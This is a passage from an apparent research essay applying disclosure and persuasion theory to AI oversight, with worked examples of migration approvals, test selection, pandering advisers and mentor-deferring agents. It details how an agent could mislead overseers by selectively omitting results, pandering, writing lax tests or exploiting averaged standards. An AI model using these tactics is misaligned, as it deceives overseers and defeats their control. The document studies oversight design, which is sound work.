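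An assistant may have to interfere with what the human sees to pass on something only it knows. Suppose a human asks for a list of the available versions of a software package, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the rest of the system. If the assistant cannot talk to her, the best it can do is remove the incompatible versions from the list. She can then pick any version she sees, even if she doesn't know that the assistant has edited the list. If she does know how the assistant edits, she learns more from the shorter list than she would from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with a free and unlimited way to send messages doesn't need to interfere to share what it knows. They point out that, in practice, messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

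The assistant may also interfere to find out what the human wants. In another example, a human chooses between two computers, both designed for ordinary processors. The assistant will later have to choose on her behalf between an ordinary machine and one with graphics processors, but her current choice will not reveal which she prefers. If the assistant makes one of the two look like a graphics machine, it will learn her preference. Here the assistant goes beyond leaving things out and shows her something false. A ban on false statements would rule this out, and the assistant would not need to do it if the human could state her preference.

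The remaining reason is human error. Suppose a human must choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which only identifies the better setting. With the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4.

Emmons and colleagues assume that she makes more mistakes when less seems to be at stake. In their *Boltzmann* model of choice, if the better option is worth u more than the other, she picks it with probability

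1 / (1 + e^(−βu))

where a higher β means fewer mistakes. With β = 1, she picks the better setting 98 percent of the time after reading the summary, for an average payoff of 3.93. After reading the manual, she picks it 99.9 percent of the time when it is worth 7 but only 73 percent of the time when it is worth 1. Her average payoff is then 3.86, so the assistant does better to show her the summary.

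This depends on how error-prone she is. With β = 0.1, her choices are close to random and the manual becomes the better option, at 2.60 compared with 2.39 for the summary. Knowing that 7 is at stake improves her choice noticeably, while the summary makes it only slightly better than chance. An assistant would need a good model of its user to know which document to show.

Emmons and colleagues also simulate a game in which the human picks one of five products. Each product's value is the sum of two numbers. The human sees one, and the assistant sees the other for some of the products. The assistant can hide products from the human, but she then loses her own information about them. When the assistant has no private information, hiding products only lowers the payoff. The more it knows, the more products it should hide, up to a point. If the human chooses almost at random, the assistant should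 hide four of the five, which amounts to making the choice for her.

An overseer who discovers that an agent has left something out therefore can't conclude that the agent's goals are wrong. An agent that favours one software version for its own reasons would also shorten the list, and the overseer would need to know which versions are compatible to tell which kind of agent it has.

### An adviser who gives no value to doing nothing

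AI agents seem likely to have a small conflict of interest with their overseers, somewhere between full agreement and simply wanting approval. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) study an adviser who agrees with the decision-maker about the value of every project but gets nothing if she chooses none of them. An agent rewarded for finished tasks could be in this position. It may want the best available fix for a database as much as its overseer does, but place no value on leaving the database alone.

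In one example, project 1 is worth 1 or 7, and project 2 is worth 4 or 6. All four combinations are equally likely, and only the adviser knows which is true. The adviser recommends a project, and the decision-maker either accepts it or does nothing, which is worth a known amount to her. The adviser cannot prove anything, so this is cheap talk.

If the adviser always recommends the better project, a recommendation of project 1 means it is worth 7. A recommendation of project 2 means it is worth either 4 or 6, with an average of 5. As long as doing nothing is worth no more than 5, the decision-maker accepts either recommendation and gets 6 on average.

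Now suppose doing nothing is worth 5.2. She would refuse project 2 whenever an honest adviser recommended it. He would then do better to recommend project 1 even when it is worth only 1, since he gets nothing from a refusal. In the equilibrium that Che and colleagues describe, he *panders*, meaning he biases his advice towards the project that looks better when recommended. When project 1 is worth 1 and project 2 is worth 4, he recommends project 1 a third of the time. Project 2 is then more likely to be worth 6 when he recommends it, which raises its average value to 5.2. She always accepts project 1 and accepts project 2 a quarter of the time. That acceptance rate makes him indifferent between the two recommendations when he panders, because a certain 1 is worth the same to him as a one-in-four chance of 4.

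Her average payoff is now 5.75, lower than the 6 she got when doing nothing was worth less. Both of them would be better off if he could be honest and she could believe him. If doing nothing is worth more than 5.5, she ignores his advice altogether.

The adviser panders towards project 1, even though project 2 has the higher average value (5 compared with 4), because the decision-maker responds to how good a project looks once the adviser has ranked it first. So an agent might push a fix that sounds impressive when recommended, such as a complete redesign, over a modest one that is usually better.

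Che and colleagues find that the decision-maker can reduce pandering by committing to a rule for responding to advice, but under a mild condition even the best possible rule cannot eliminate it. Whenever communication involves pandering, she would do better to let the adviser decide, which in this example brings her average back to 6. This is an awkward result for human oversight, although it depends on the two agreeing about everything except the value of doing nothing. She would do better still if she could see a recommended project's true value before deciding, because the adviser would then have no reason to misrepresent it. She would accept every project worth 6 or 7, reject those worth 4, and get 6.3 on average.

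### Agents that defer to a mentor

Another approach to safety is to build an agent that hands difficult decisions to a trusted human mentor. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove unusually general guarantees for an idealised agent of this kind. The agent keeps a large set of hypotheses about how the world works and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step, it takes the most probable hypotheses until their combined probability reaches β, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward under those hypotheses. It lets the mentor act instead if the mentor seems likely to do sufficiently better, or if every policy has a worst-case reward of zero.

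In the long run, the agent's policy earns at least as much reward as the mentor's would, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. The main safety result is that if β is close enough to 1, then with high probability the agent will never be the first to cause an unprecedented event, although the mentor might be. This is because a hypothesis can match the real world exactly until the event happens and then predict zero reward forever. No evidence can count against such a hypothesis until the event occurs. If β is high enough, the hypothesis stays in the agent's set, and any policy that would cause the event straight away has a worst-case reward of zero.

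In Cohen and Hutter's model, the mentor chooses the action directly, based on the whole history of actions, observations and rewards rather than on a report from the agent. A real overseer would probably depend on such a report, so the agent's choice of which facts to include would affect what the overseer does.

The performance guarantee would still hold, but it would be weaker, because it compares the agent with how the mentor would actually behave from that point on. Suppose the reward counts correct decisions about migrations. A fully informed mentor would decide correctly 100 times out of 100, while a mentor who sees only the results of the agent's best test would do so 70 times. An agent that decides correctly 70 times would match the second mentor and satisfy the guarantee.

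The safety guarantee has a similar gap, because it exempts actions that the mentor chooses. Cohen and Hutter say that ruling out a catastrophe requires trusting the mentor not to cause it. If the agent selects the facts, that trust must hold *given what the agent shows*. With the agent's best test, even a careful and rational mentor approves 30 unsafe migrations in 100. The theorem covers only events that have never happened, so once one of these migrations has destroyed a database, the theorem doesn't stop the agent from destroying another on its own.

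In principle, the theorem could also cover misleading reports if the event to avoid were defined as sending a report that omits a fact that would have changed the mentor's decision. If no such report had ever been sent, a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably not send the first one. But every summary leaves out facts, and a single misleading omission during an early period of supervised work would remove the protection.

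The agent might also need to be extremely pessimistic. Cohen and Hutter's bound on the probability of failure is (1 − β) divided by the prior probability of the hypothesis that the event brings zero reward for ever. If that prior is one in a thousand, β must be at least 0.99999 for the bound to be 1 percent or lower. Hypotheses about complicated events, such as misleading omissions, would typically have even lower priors. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that nobody could run their agent as defined, except with a very simple set of hypotheses.

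Later work still compares the agent with a mentor. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), the mentor follows a fixed policy, which need not be the best one, and when asked, shows the agent what the mentor would do with the current input. Over time, the agent avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this to an agent that must also earn reward. It mostly acts on its own but asks for help in unfamiliar situations. If such an agent wrote its own questions, the mentor would respond to the agent's account of the input, and the agent would be compared with someone who had read only that account. Most questions would also come from unfamiliar situations, where the mentor has the least experience of how the agent reports.

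## Rules on what must be shown and who checks it

An overseer who cannot change what an agent wants can still set rules for what the agent must show. These rules can cover what the agent says, who picks the evidence, how missing evidence counts, or how useful the agent's reports must be on average.

### Say only what is true

A ban on false statements stops lying if somebody can check the statements. It also makes the agent more believable, which can help the agent more than the overseer. In the earlier migration example, the safety score is between 0 and 1 and the approval threshold is 0.6. If the agent could lie, the overseer would ignore it and refuse everything. Under the ban, the agent can get 80 approvals in 100 by truthfully saying "the score is at least 0.2", and the overseer still gains nothing on average.

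With a threshold of 0.4, the ban can hurt the agent. An overseer who ignored the agent would now approve everything, but if the agent always knows the score, an overseer who insists on proof can end up approving only the 60 in 100 that deserve it. Titova and Zhang note that, in general, a sender who has to tell the truth can be better or worse off than one who is free to say anything.

### Show everything

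In the example with ten pass-or-fail tests, the overseer was right 91 times in 100 after seeing all ten results, but only about 50 times in 100 when the agent chose which two to show. Requiring the agent to report every result therefore works well if the overseer can read them all and tell whether any are missing. Long reports can mislead a trusting reader, as in the housing simulation, but missing results are usually the harder problem.

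In one of Arieli and Stewart's examples, half of all products are good. A buyer gains 1 from adopting a good product and loses 3 from adopting a bad one, so the buyer adopts only if a product is at least 75 percent likely to be good. The seller runs its trials in private, and the buyer doesn't know how many it could run. Suppose that after each trial the seller has a 50 percent chance of being able to run another, so that it can run two on average.

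Requiring the seller to report every trial changes how it designs its trials but not how often the buyer adopts a product. Under this rule, the seller would run one trial that all good products and a third of bad ones pass, and the buyer would adopt two thirds of all products. Without the rule, the seller gets the same result by repeating a stricter trial, which only a fifth of bad products pass, and showing a pass if it gets one.

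A reporting duty that nobody enforces can leave the buyer worse off than no duty at all. Suppose the buyer believes that the seller reports every trial, but the seller secretly repeats the laxer trial and shows only a pass. Half the bad products then get a pass, and the buyer loses 0.25 on average for each product the seller offers. Without the duty, the buyer would have expected the seller to select which results to show, and would have broken even. An overseer who relies on full reporting therefore needs a log that the agent cannot edit and that records each test before its result is known, as registries do for clinical trials.

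The overseer could also punish omissions that come to light later. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, model a firm that can be sued for failing to disclose bad news. This risk leads the firm to disclose less good news, presumably because investors already take silence as a good sign. They still conclude that stricter law may be an efficient way to get more information to investors, particularly when disclosure would give away commercial secrets.

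### Fill in a template fixed in advance

A template lists the facts that every report must include, and it is set before anyone knows how those facts will turn out. In *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, Fishman and Hagerty (1990) study an informed party who can prove some, but not all, of what it knows. They show that limiting the party's choice of what to disclose can make disclosures more informative and improve decisions, but only under certain circumstances.

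An example from Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, helps to show how much choice is best. Each of five independent facts is equally likely to count for or against approval. The overseer wants to approve if at least three are favourable, but the report has room for only two. There are 32 equally likely combinations of facts, and the number of wrong decisions depends on which pairs of favourable facts earn approval:

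| Pairs that earn approval | Wrong decisions in 32 cases |
|---|---|
| Any two facts | 10 |
| Facts 1 and 2 only, as in a fixed template | 10 |
| Two neighbours in the list from 1 to 5 | 5 |
| Two from the same group, {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5} | 4 |

With a free choice, all ten mistakes are wrong approvals, because the agent gets approval whenever exactly two facts are favourable. With the fixed template, nine of the ten are wrong refusals, because the favourable facts are often not the ones the template requires. The rule with two groups produces no wrong refusals. Any three favourable facts include two from the same group, so a deserving agent always has an acceptable pair to show. An agent with exactly two favourable facts has such a pair in only four of the ten possible cases.

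No other rule makes fewer than four mistakes. When exactly three facts are favourable, any pair the agent could show is also available in one of the three cases where only two of those facts are favourable. The overseer must therefore either refuse the deserving case or approve at least one of the undeserving ones. There are ten such deserving cases, and each mistake can account for at most three of them, so any rule must make at least four mistakes.

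A fixed template also leaves out facts that matter only in particular cases. In the housing simulation, showing the same ten features for every home left more than twice as much error as choosing ten separately for each home. A box for "anything else we should know" would let the agent report unusual facts, but the agent would then choose which ones to mention.

If the agent sees the template before it does the work, it can also prepare for it. Suppose the agent can make any two of the ten tests pass whether or not the action is safe, and the overseer knows this. If the template names tests 1 and 2, the agent makes those two pass, and the overseer learns nothing from them, so it refuses every action and is right 50 times in 100. If the overseer draws two tests at random after the work is finished, an action that passes both is still 73 percent likely to be safe. That is enough for approval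 at the 70 percent threshold, and the overseer is right 72 times in 100.

### Let the overseer pick what to inspect

If the agent hasn't tampered with any tests, two passes in a random draw raise the probability of safety from 0.5 to 0.80. A naive overseer wrongly reached the same figure when the agent picked the passes. With a random draw it is correct, so the overseer doesn't need to guess what the agent left out or how many tests it ran. The overseer, or someone else other than the agent, must make the draw.

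| How the two tests are chosen | Approvals per 100 | Unsafe approvals | Overseer right per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent picks both, and the overseer is sophisticated | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| The overseer draws two from all ten | 40 | 8 | 74 |
| The agent strikes out one test, then the overseer draws two | 49 | 10 | 79 |

In the last row, the agent regains a little choice. Striking out a failure helps a safe action a lot, because it usually fails only one or two tests, and helps an unsafe action less, because it typically fails six. The overseer does better overall, even if wrong approvals count more than wrong refusals, as its threshold of 0.7 implies.

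Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, study what an overseer should inspect when they can check only one of two facts. In one example, an employer wants to hire a worker whose average performance in two previous jobs was good enough, but has time to interview only one previous employer. Suppose each performance is a number between 0 and 1, with all pairs equally likely, and the employer wants to hire if the two numbers add up to at least 1.

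If the employer always checks the number for the first job and hires when it is at least 0.5, it makes the wrong decision a quarter of the time. Random checks do no better here. Suppose the worker claims a number for each job, and the employer then tosses a coin to decide which claim to check. Deserving workers tell the truth and get the job. An undeserving worker can report one number truthfully and exaggerate the other, so half of them get through. Half of all workers are undeserving, so the error rate is again a quarter.

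The employer does better by letting the worker choose which job to prove, but requiring a performance of at least 2/3 in it. This lowers the error rate to 1/6. The employer can wrongly refuse a worker whose performances in both jobs are a little below 2/3, or wrongly hire one whose performance is high in one job and very low in the other. The wrong refusals form one region and the wrong hires form two, one for each job in which the worker could be strong. Each region has an area of 1/18.

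Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule with a single check can have an error rate below one sixth. For example, suppose a deserving worker has performances of 0.5 and 0.6, while one undeserving worker has 0.5 and 0.3 and another has 0.2 and 0.6. Each undeserving worker can make the same claims as the deserving one and pass one of the two possible checks. Under any such rule, the error probabilities for these three workers add up to at least 1. The square of all possible workers contains enough separate groups of this kind to make the overall error rate at least one sixth.

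An overseer should sometimes let the agent choose what to show, because the agent knows where to find a high number, and a high number is convincing on its own. In the ten-test example, though, one or two passes are weak evidence because even an unsafe action almost always has them.

Random checks help most when neither fact is very informative alone. In another of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, a lawyer claims that two testimonies contradict each other, and the judge can investigate only one witness. An agent might likewise claim that a backup is on a different server from the live database, when the overseer can look up only one of the two locations. With ten servers and all pairs equally likely, the claim is false one time in ten. Suppose the agent must name both locations before a coin toss decides which one the overseer checks. To make a false claim, the agent must misreport at least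 one location, and the overseer catches it half the time, so the overseer is wrong in 5 percent of cases. The best rule without randomness, which asks the agent to show one location other than server 1, is wrong in 9 percent.

The agent has to make its claims before it knows which of the two facts the overseer will check, because otherwise it could say anything it liked about the other. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) explain that random checking leads the speaker to reveal more than the listener eventually verifies.

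When there are two facts, an overseer who is willing to check at random can always keep the error rate to a third or less. If the agent deserves approval in a share d of cases, refusing everything is wrong with probability d, and tossing a coin is wrong with probability at most (1 − d)/2. The overseer can choose whichever option has the lower error rate, and that rate is never more than a third.

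Two rules with the same error rate can still lead to different kinds of mistakes. In one of the 2004 examples, a random check and a demand for one high value each lead to 8 mistakes in 25 cases. All 8 are wrong approvals with the random check, while the demand for a high value leads to 4 wrong approvals and 4 wrong refusals. The demand for a high value would be preferable if a wrong approval could destroy a database.

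### Announce how missing evidence counts

An overseer could also announce a rule for missing evidence, such as "no proof, no approval". We have seen that for a yes-or-no decision, committing to the best such rule gets the overseer no more than the best equilibrium without commitment. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2015) extends this result to decisions of degree.

In their example, a dean wants to pay a professor as close as possible to the professor's value, and the professor wants as much as possible. Half of all professors have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter can prove that they are worth 90, and the remaining quarter have bad news that makes them worth 30. Professors with good news show it and get 90. Those with bad news hide it, so the dean pays 50 to everyone who shows nothing.

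Promising to reward honesty would not help the dean. Professors with bad news would reveal it only if doing so paid at least as much as silence. But they are worth less than professors with no evidence, so paying them more would be worse for the dean than paying both groups 50.

Hart and colleagues prove that commitment is similarly useless whenever several conditions hold. The sender always wants a higher reward, and can show all of its evidence or pretend to have less. The receiver has a single best reward for any belief, and its payoff falls as the actual reward moves away from that best one. The last condition is *truth-leaning*, which Jiang (2020) summarises in *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Action Evidence Games*: the sender tells the whole truth when indifferent, and the receiver takes unexpected disclosures at face value.

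Without truth-leaning, the outcome can be much worse. In a variant of the example, some professors have both good and bad news and are worth only 42. Nobody shows any evidence, and the dean pays everyone 60. A professor with only good news gains nothing by showing it, because the dean would assume they were also hiding bad news. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) shows that, in general, the best outcome for the receiver also emerges if groups of senders can jointly switch to a strategy that benefits them. An overseer could achieve the same outcome more directly by announcing in advance which evidence will earn a better decision. So commitment can help an overseer avoid a bad equilibrium, even when it cannot improve on the best one.

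A promise not to hold silence against the agent makes decisions less accurate. If the dean had to treat professors who show nothing as if they had no evidence, those professors would all get 60, and the dean's average squared error would rise from 150 to 225. Professors with no evidence would now get what they are worth, but those hiding bad news would get 30 too much instead of 20. Hart and colleagues apply this to the right to remain silent in US criminal law, which forbids judges and juries to draw adverse conclusions from a defendant's refusal to give information. They argue that such conclusions should be allowed. Their argument is only about accuracy, and a defendant may need protection for other reasons.

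Commitment can matter a great deal when the overseer has three options. We can adapt a counterexample from Glazer and Rubinstein's 2006 paper. Suppose 60 percent of migrations need a scheduled outage. The agent can prove that an outage is needed, but not that it isn't. The overseer can approve the migration as written, approve it with an outage, or refuse. It gains 1 from the right kind of approval, loses 1 from the wrong kind, and gets 0 from refusing. The agent would rather avoid an outage, but prefers any approval to a refusal.

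The overseer's best rule is to approve a migration with an outage if the agent proves that one is needed, and to refuse it otherwise. The agent then always reveals when an outage is needed, and the overseer gains 0.6 on average. Without commitment, the overseer could not keep to this rule, because it would know that any migration without proof was safe as written and would approve it. An agent that expected this would hide the need for an outage, and in equilibrium the overseer gains only 0.2 on average. To gain the other 0.4, the overseer must keep refusing 40 of every 100 migrations even though it knows they are fine, which a human reviewer with a deadline would find hard.

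*Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) reports Sher's finding that commitment remains unnecessary with more than two options if the receiver's and sender's payoffs have a certain concave relationship. It also finds that commitment can matter when a sender wants to inform as well as persuade. In that case, even a small desire to persuade can make communication much less accurate if the receiver cannot commit.

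Human senders may also differ from those in the theory. In an experiment, Osun and Ozbay, whose paper is also called *Evidence Games*, found that commitment did improve the receiver's decisions. They attribute this to lying aversion, which can lead people to reveal bad news even when doing so lowers their reward. An overseer could benefit from commitment in this way only if its agent had a similar aversion to lying.

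### If the agent writes the tests

The rules above mostly take the tests as given. If the agent writes the tests, it can often choose them to suit the reporting rule. Suppose it can write ten tests that every safe action passes, and can set how often unsafe actions pass. If it must report all ten results, it can let unsafe actions pass each test about 92 percent of the time, so that 3/7 of them pass all ten. If the overseer instead draws two tests at random, the agent can give unsafe actions the same chance of passing both by setting the pass rate to about 65 percent.

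Under either rule, the overseer approves 71 actions in 100, including 21 unsafe ones. With the original tests, it approved 3 unsafe actions in 100 when it saw the full record and 8 when it saw a random draw. With a threshold of 0.7, the overseer considers a wrong approval 7/3 times as bad as a wrong refusal, so it now does no better than if it refused everything.

The agent may not need different tests for different rules. It could write ten tests that all fail to detect the same faults, so that 3/7 of unsafe actions pass all ten. The overseer would then learn nothing new by drawing more tests from the list. A template could prevent this if the overseer wrote the tests as well as the list of results to report.

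The number of results an agent withholds is a poor measure of how well the overseer is informed. *Strategic Withholding and Imprecision in Asset Measurement*, by Bertomeu, Cheynel and Cianciaruso, studies what a firm should measure when its managers can hide the results. Less precise measurement can reduce withholding, but in the paper's basic model it never makes the firm more valuable. Similarly, an agent could have fewer bad results to hide because its tests were too crude to find them.

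### Set a standard for the whole disclosure policy

An overseer who cannot write the tests could instead require the agent's reports to be useful enough on average. *Constrained Information Design* (Doval and Skreta, 2021) adds such a requirement to the courtroom example. The judge has time to listen to either the prosecutor or her own source of information, so the prosecutor must offer an investigation that leaves her at least as well off as her own source would.

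In the original migration example, suppose the overseer could run the first test suite itself and be right 83 times in 100. The agent's best test no longer meets the standard, because it left the overseer right only 70 times. The agent can instead offer a test that passes all 30 safe migrations and 17 of the 70 unsafe ones. The overseer is then right 83 times and approves 47 migrations, compared with 60 without the standard and 41 with its own suite. It still approves 17 unsafe migrations and is no better off than if it had used its own suite.

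A stricter standard reduces these mistakes one for one. If the overseer must be right 90 times in 100, the agent can get only 40 approvals, 10 of them unsafe. If the overseer must be right all 100 times, the agent must again disclose everything. An overseer with a better alternative to the agent's report can therefore demand more from the report, even if it never uses the alternative.

Doval and Skreta give a general method for solving such problems. They assign a weight to each constraint, add the weighted constraints to the sender's payoff, and find the concave closure of the sum. With N possible states and K constraints, the sender never needs more than N + K posteriors. In the courtroom example, two are enough, so the prosecutor needs no third kind of finding.

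Somebody still has to measure whether the agent meets the standard, which requires finding out whether refused migrations would have been safe. The agent can also exploit a standard that applies only to the average across all migrations. Suppose that 50 of 100 migrations are routine and 50 affect the billing system, and that the prior probability of being safe is 0.3 for each kind. If the agent cares only about the billing migrations, it can reveal everything about the routine ones and use its best test on the rest. The overseer then decides correctly on all 50 routine migrations and 35 of the billing ones. The total of 85 meets the standard of 83, but the overseer approves 30 billing migrations, 15 of which are unsafe. To prevent this, the overseer would have to apply the standard separately to billing migrations, which requires knowing where the agent has most to gain.

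## Changing what the AI knows, what it gains, or who else speaks

In the last example, the agent met a standard for its reports and still steered the billing decisions. It knew more than the overseer, it gained from approval, and nobody else was reporting. A developer can try to change each of these conditions instead of regulating the reports.

### Limiting what the agent can find out

A developer can stop an agent from running certain checks or reading certain logs. Ichihashi (2019), in *Limiting Sender's Information in Bayesian Persuasion*, models this by adding a third player, a designer, who sets the most informative test the sender may run. The sender then chooses that test or any less informative version of it, and the receiver sees which test was chosen and its result. The main results are for a receiver with two options, such as approving and refusing.

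In the original migration example, a limit of this kind does not help the overseer. Suppose the agent may run only the first test suite, which 90 percent of safe migrations and 20 percent of unsafe ones pass. With plain reporting, the overseer would be right 83 times in 100. But the agent can blur the results by reporting a pass for all 41 migrations that pass and for just under a quarter of the 59 that fail. The overseer knows this and still approves about 55 migrations, 5 fewer than with the agent's best test. Half of those approved are unsafe, and the overseer is right 70 times in 100, the same as with the agent's best test or with no report at all.

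Ichihashi proves that this happens whenever the sender prefers the same action in every state. If there are only two states, a limit cannot help the receiver, no matter how many options she has. It can only reduce what she learns.

A limit can help when the two sides agree about some of the bad cases. We can adapt one of Ichihashi's examples, with three equally common kinds of migration:

| Kind of migration | Overseer's gain from approving | Agent's gain from approval |
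|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 |
| Locks the customer table for an hour | −1 | 1 |
| Deletes records | −1 | −1 |

An agent that can tell all three kinds of migration apart groups the safe ones with the ones that lock the table. The overseer approves both kinds and gains nothing on average. If the agent can find out only whether a migration is safe, any unsafe migration it adds to the "approve" group is as likely to delete records as to lock the table. Adding one therefore gains the agent nothing on average, so it has no reason to misreport. If it loses slightly more than 1 from deleted records, it strictly prefers to report honestly. When it reports honestly, the overseer approves only safe migrations and gains 1/3 on average.

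The limit works because it keeps the agent from telling harm it minds from harm it doesn't. To find the best limit, Ichihashi imagines a game with the roles reversed, where the agent decides and the overseer chooses what the agent learns. If any limit can help the overseer, the best one is the test the overseer would choose in that game.

Suppose a migration's value to the overseer is uniform between −3 and 2, and the agent gets that value plus 2 if the migration is done. An agent that can measure the value exactly gets every migration above −2 approved, and the overseer gains nothing on average. In the reversed game, the overseer would tell the agent only whether the value is above −1. Migrations below −1 have an average value of −2, which cancels the agent's bonus, so the agent is willing to give them up. If the agent can learn only whether the value is above −1, the overseer gains 0.3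 on average, compared with 0.4 under full information. Ichihashi shows with a counterexample that this method can fail when the receiver has three options.

Limiting what the agent knows can also backfire if the agent can stay silent about what it finds. As in Dye's model, an agent that isn't allowed to run some checks has an honest reason to say nothing about them. If the overseer doesn't know which checks are forbidden, the agent can stay silent about a bad result, and the overseer can't tell whether the agent ran the check. The developer would therefore have to tell the overseer which checks are forbidden. The agent also can't repair a fault that it isn't allowed to look for.

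### Removing the agent's stake

The developer could instead change the agent's payoff. If the agent gets the same payoff whatever the overseer decides, every test is equally good for it, so it has no reason to choose an informative test over a misleading one, or the reverse. If testing takes any effort, the agent runs no tests, so the overseer rejects everything and is right 70 times in 100.

Making the stake smaller does not have the same effect as removing it. An agent that gains only 0.001 from approval has the same step-shaped graph as before, but with a lower step, so its best test is unchanged and it still gets 60 approvals in 100.

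Rewarding the agent when the overseer decides correctly gives it a reason to inform the overseer. Its payoff graph is then the V-shaped graph of the overseer's chance of being right, so full disclosure is best. As we saw earlier, this holds even if the agent is also rewarded for approval, as long as the reward for a correct decision is at least as large.

A refused migration never runs, though, so the developer may have to base the reward on approved migrations alone. If people rarely notice damage, a penalty for it may then be too small to change what the agent discloses. If the agent gets 1 for each approved migration that appears to work, and people notice only one damaged case in ten, the penalty for noticed damage must be above 9 before the agent prefers to disclose everything.

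A reward for accuracy can also distort the work if the agent writes the migrations. The agent could make the overseer right 100 times in 100 by writing migrations so obviously broken that nobody would approve them. The developer wants the agent to improve the overseer's decisions through its reports, not by doing worse work that is easier to judge.

### Objectives that ignore one path

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a general way to train an agent to pursue a reward while ignoring one route to it. The paper calls a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to define a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs are one of its examples.

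Their method starts from a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. An agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a path of arrows leads from the agent's action through that variable to its reward. A *path-specific objective* cuts this path when calculating the reward, although the path still exists in the world. Let U(a, Z) be the reward when the agent takes action a and the delicate variable has the value Z. Then

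ordinary objective: maximise U(a, Z when the agent takes a)

path-specific objective: maximise U(a, Z when the agent takes a default action)

In their simplest experiment, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns a reward of 1 and a short one earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person will stay put, so pushing would not increase that reward, and the agent takes the long route. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short route, because it calculates from the person's current position.

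We can apply Farquhar and colleagues' method to approval requests, which they do not discuss, by treating the overseer's decision as delicate. The developer chooses a default report, such as the complete results of tests the developer wrote. The agent's reward for finishing a migration depends on what the overseer would have decided after reading the default report on that migration. The agent's own report still affects the overseer's actual decision, but not the agent's reward. If 30 migrations in 100 are safe and the default report reveals which, the agent gets credit for 30, whether its own reports win 30 approvals or 60.

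The agent still has a reason to write safe migrations, because those are the ones the overseer would approve after reading the default report. It would lose this reason if the developer made its reward independent of the overseer's decision, for example by calculating the reward as if the overseer always refused.

During training, the developer could show the default report to a second overseer and base the reward on that overseer's decision. This resembles *decoupled approval*, which rewards the agent for a different action from the one it took. Farquhar and colleagues treat decoupled approval as a special case of their framework.

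An agent trained this way has no stake in its own report, so it has no reason to make the report informative. The developer would need to add a reward for the overseer's accuracy that should not depend on the path through the migration. For example, the developer could score the agent's reports on migrations that somebody else wrote.

An agent with no incentive to mislead can still write misleading reports. Farquhar and colleagues say the delicate part must also be *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Their second experiment simulates systems that recommend articles to ten types of user. When the objective ignored changes in users' tastes, those tastes drifted more slowly and the recommendations stayed about as accurate. But the tastes still drifted, and they did so even when recommendations were random, because the simulated users came to like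 whatever they saw. Similarly, an agent trained to write short reports might leave out failed checks simply because they take longer to explain.

The default report can also bring back the problem. If it includes tests that the agent wrote, the agent gains by writing lax ones. Even if the developer writes all the tests, the agent gains from a migration that passes them but fails in a way they do not cover.

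The developer must also estimate what would have happened under the default report. Experiments can show this when the effect lasts for a single step, but over several steps the developer generally needs further assumptions or a full simulation. The multi-step case matters when an overseer works with the same agent for months, because earlier reports affect how much the overseer trusts later ones. If the developer's diagram leaves out this trust, the agent can still gain by building it up and exploiting it.

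### Adding a sender with opposite interests

An overseer could also listen to a second agent. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough to inform an unsophisticated decision-maker unless the competing parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

The example with ten pass-or-fail tests shows why opposition helps. Suppose a second agent has the same results and gains if the overseer refuses. If both can show as many results as they like, the first shows every pass and the second shows every failure. Even a naive overseer then sees the full record and is right 91 times in 100, compared with 52 when the first agent alone picked two passes. The overseer doesn't need to know how many tests there were or what either agent wants.

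Most of this benefit disappears if each agent can show only two results. The overseer then usually sees two passes and two failures, whether or not the action is safe. A naive overseer refuses nearly everything and is right 55% of the time.

Opposition also works when the agents choose their tests in advance. In the original migration example, the first agent's best test leads the overseer to approve 60 of 100 migrations, 30 of which are safe. A rival that wants refusals can add a test that proves one of those 30 safe. The other 59 then include 29 safe migrations and 30 unsafe ones, so each is 49 percent likely to be safe. The overseer refuses all 59 and approves only the one proven safe.

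The first agent can win back some approvals by revealing a few of the unsafe migrations, which raises the probability that the rest are safe. The rival can then respond as it did before. Until the overseer knows whether each migration is safe, one of the two agents can always gain by revealing more, so full disclosure is the only equilibrium. If both agents wanted approval, neither would have reason to add to the first agent's test, and the overseer would still approve 60 migrations.

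The rival needs to be able to add to what the first agent reveals. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) show that the effect of competition on disclosure is ambiguous in general. They give a condition on the tests available to each sender that is necessary and sufficient for competing senders to be no less informative than colluding ones, whatever the senders want. They also find that greater competition tends to increase disclosure when each sender can run any test and correlate it with the others' tests in any way. A second agent that could not read the database would have far fewer options. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* also finds that when there are several senders, they reveal more in some settings and less in others.

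Competing agents may instead each promote their own proposal, as when several coding agents offer different fixes for the same fault. Au and Kawai, in *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), study senders who compete this way for one receiver's choice. Each sender reveals more as the number of senders grows, approaching full disclosure as that number goes to infinity.

### Many AI systems with different biases

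The systems' goals need not be exactly opposed. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study a user who can consult several AI systems, none of which shares her goals. Each provider commits to a policy for how its system will converse, for example by fixing the model's weights. The user knows these policies, questions the systems over several rounds and then acts. She may know things that the systems don't, but all the systems have the same information.

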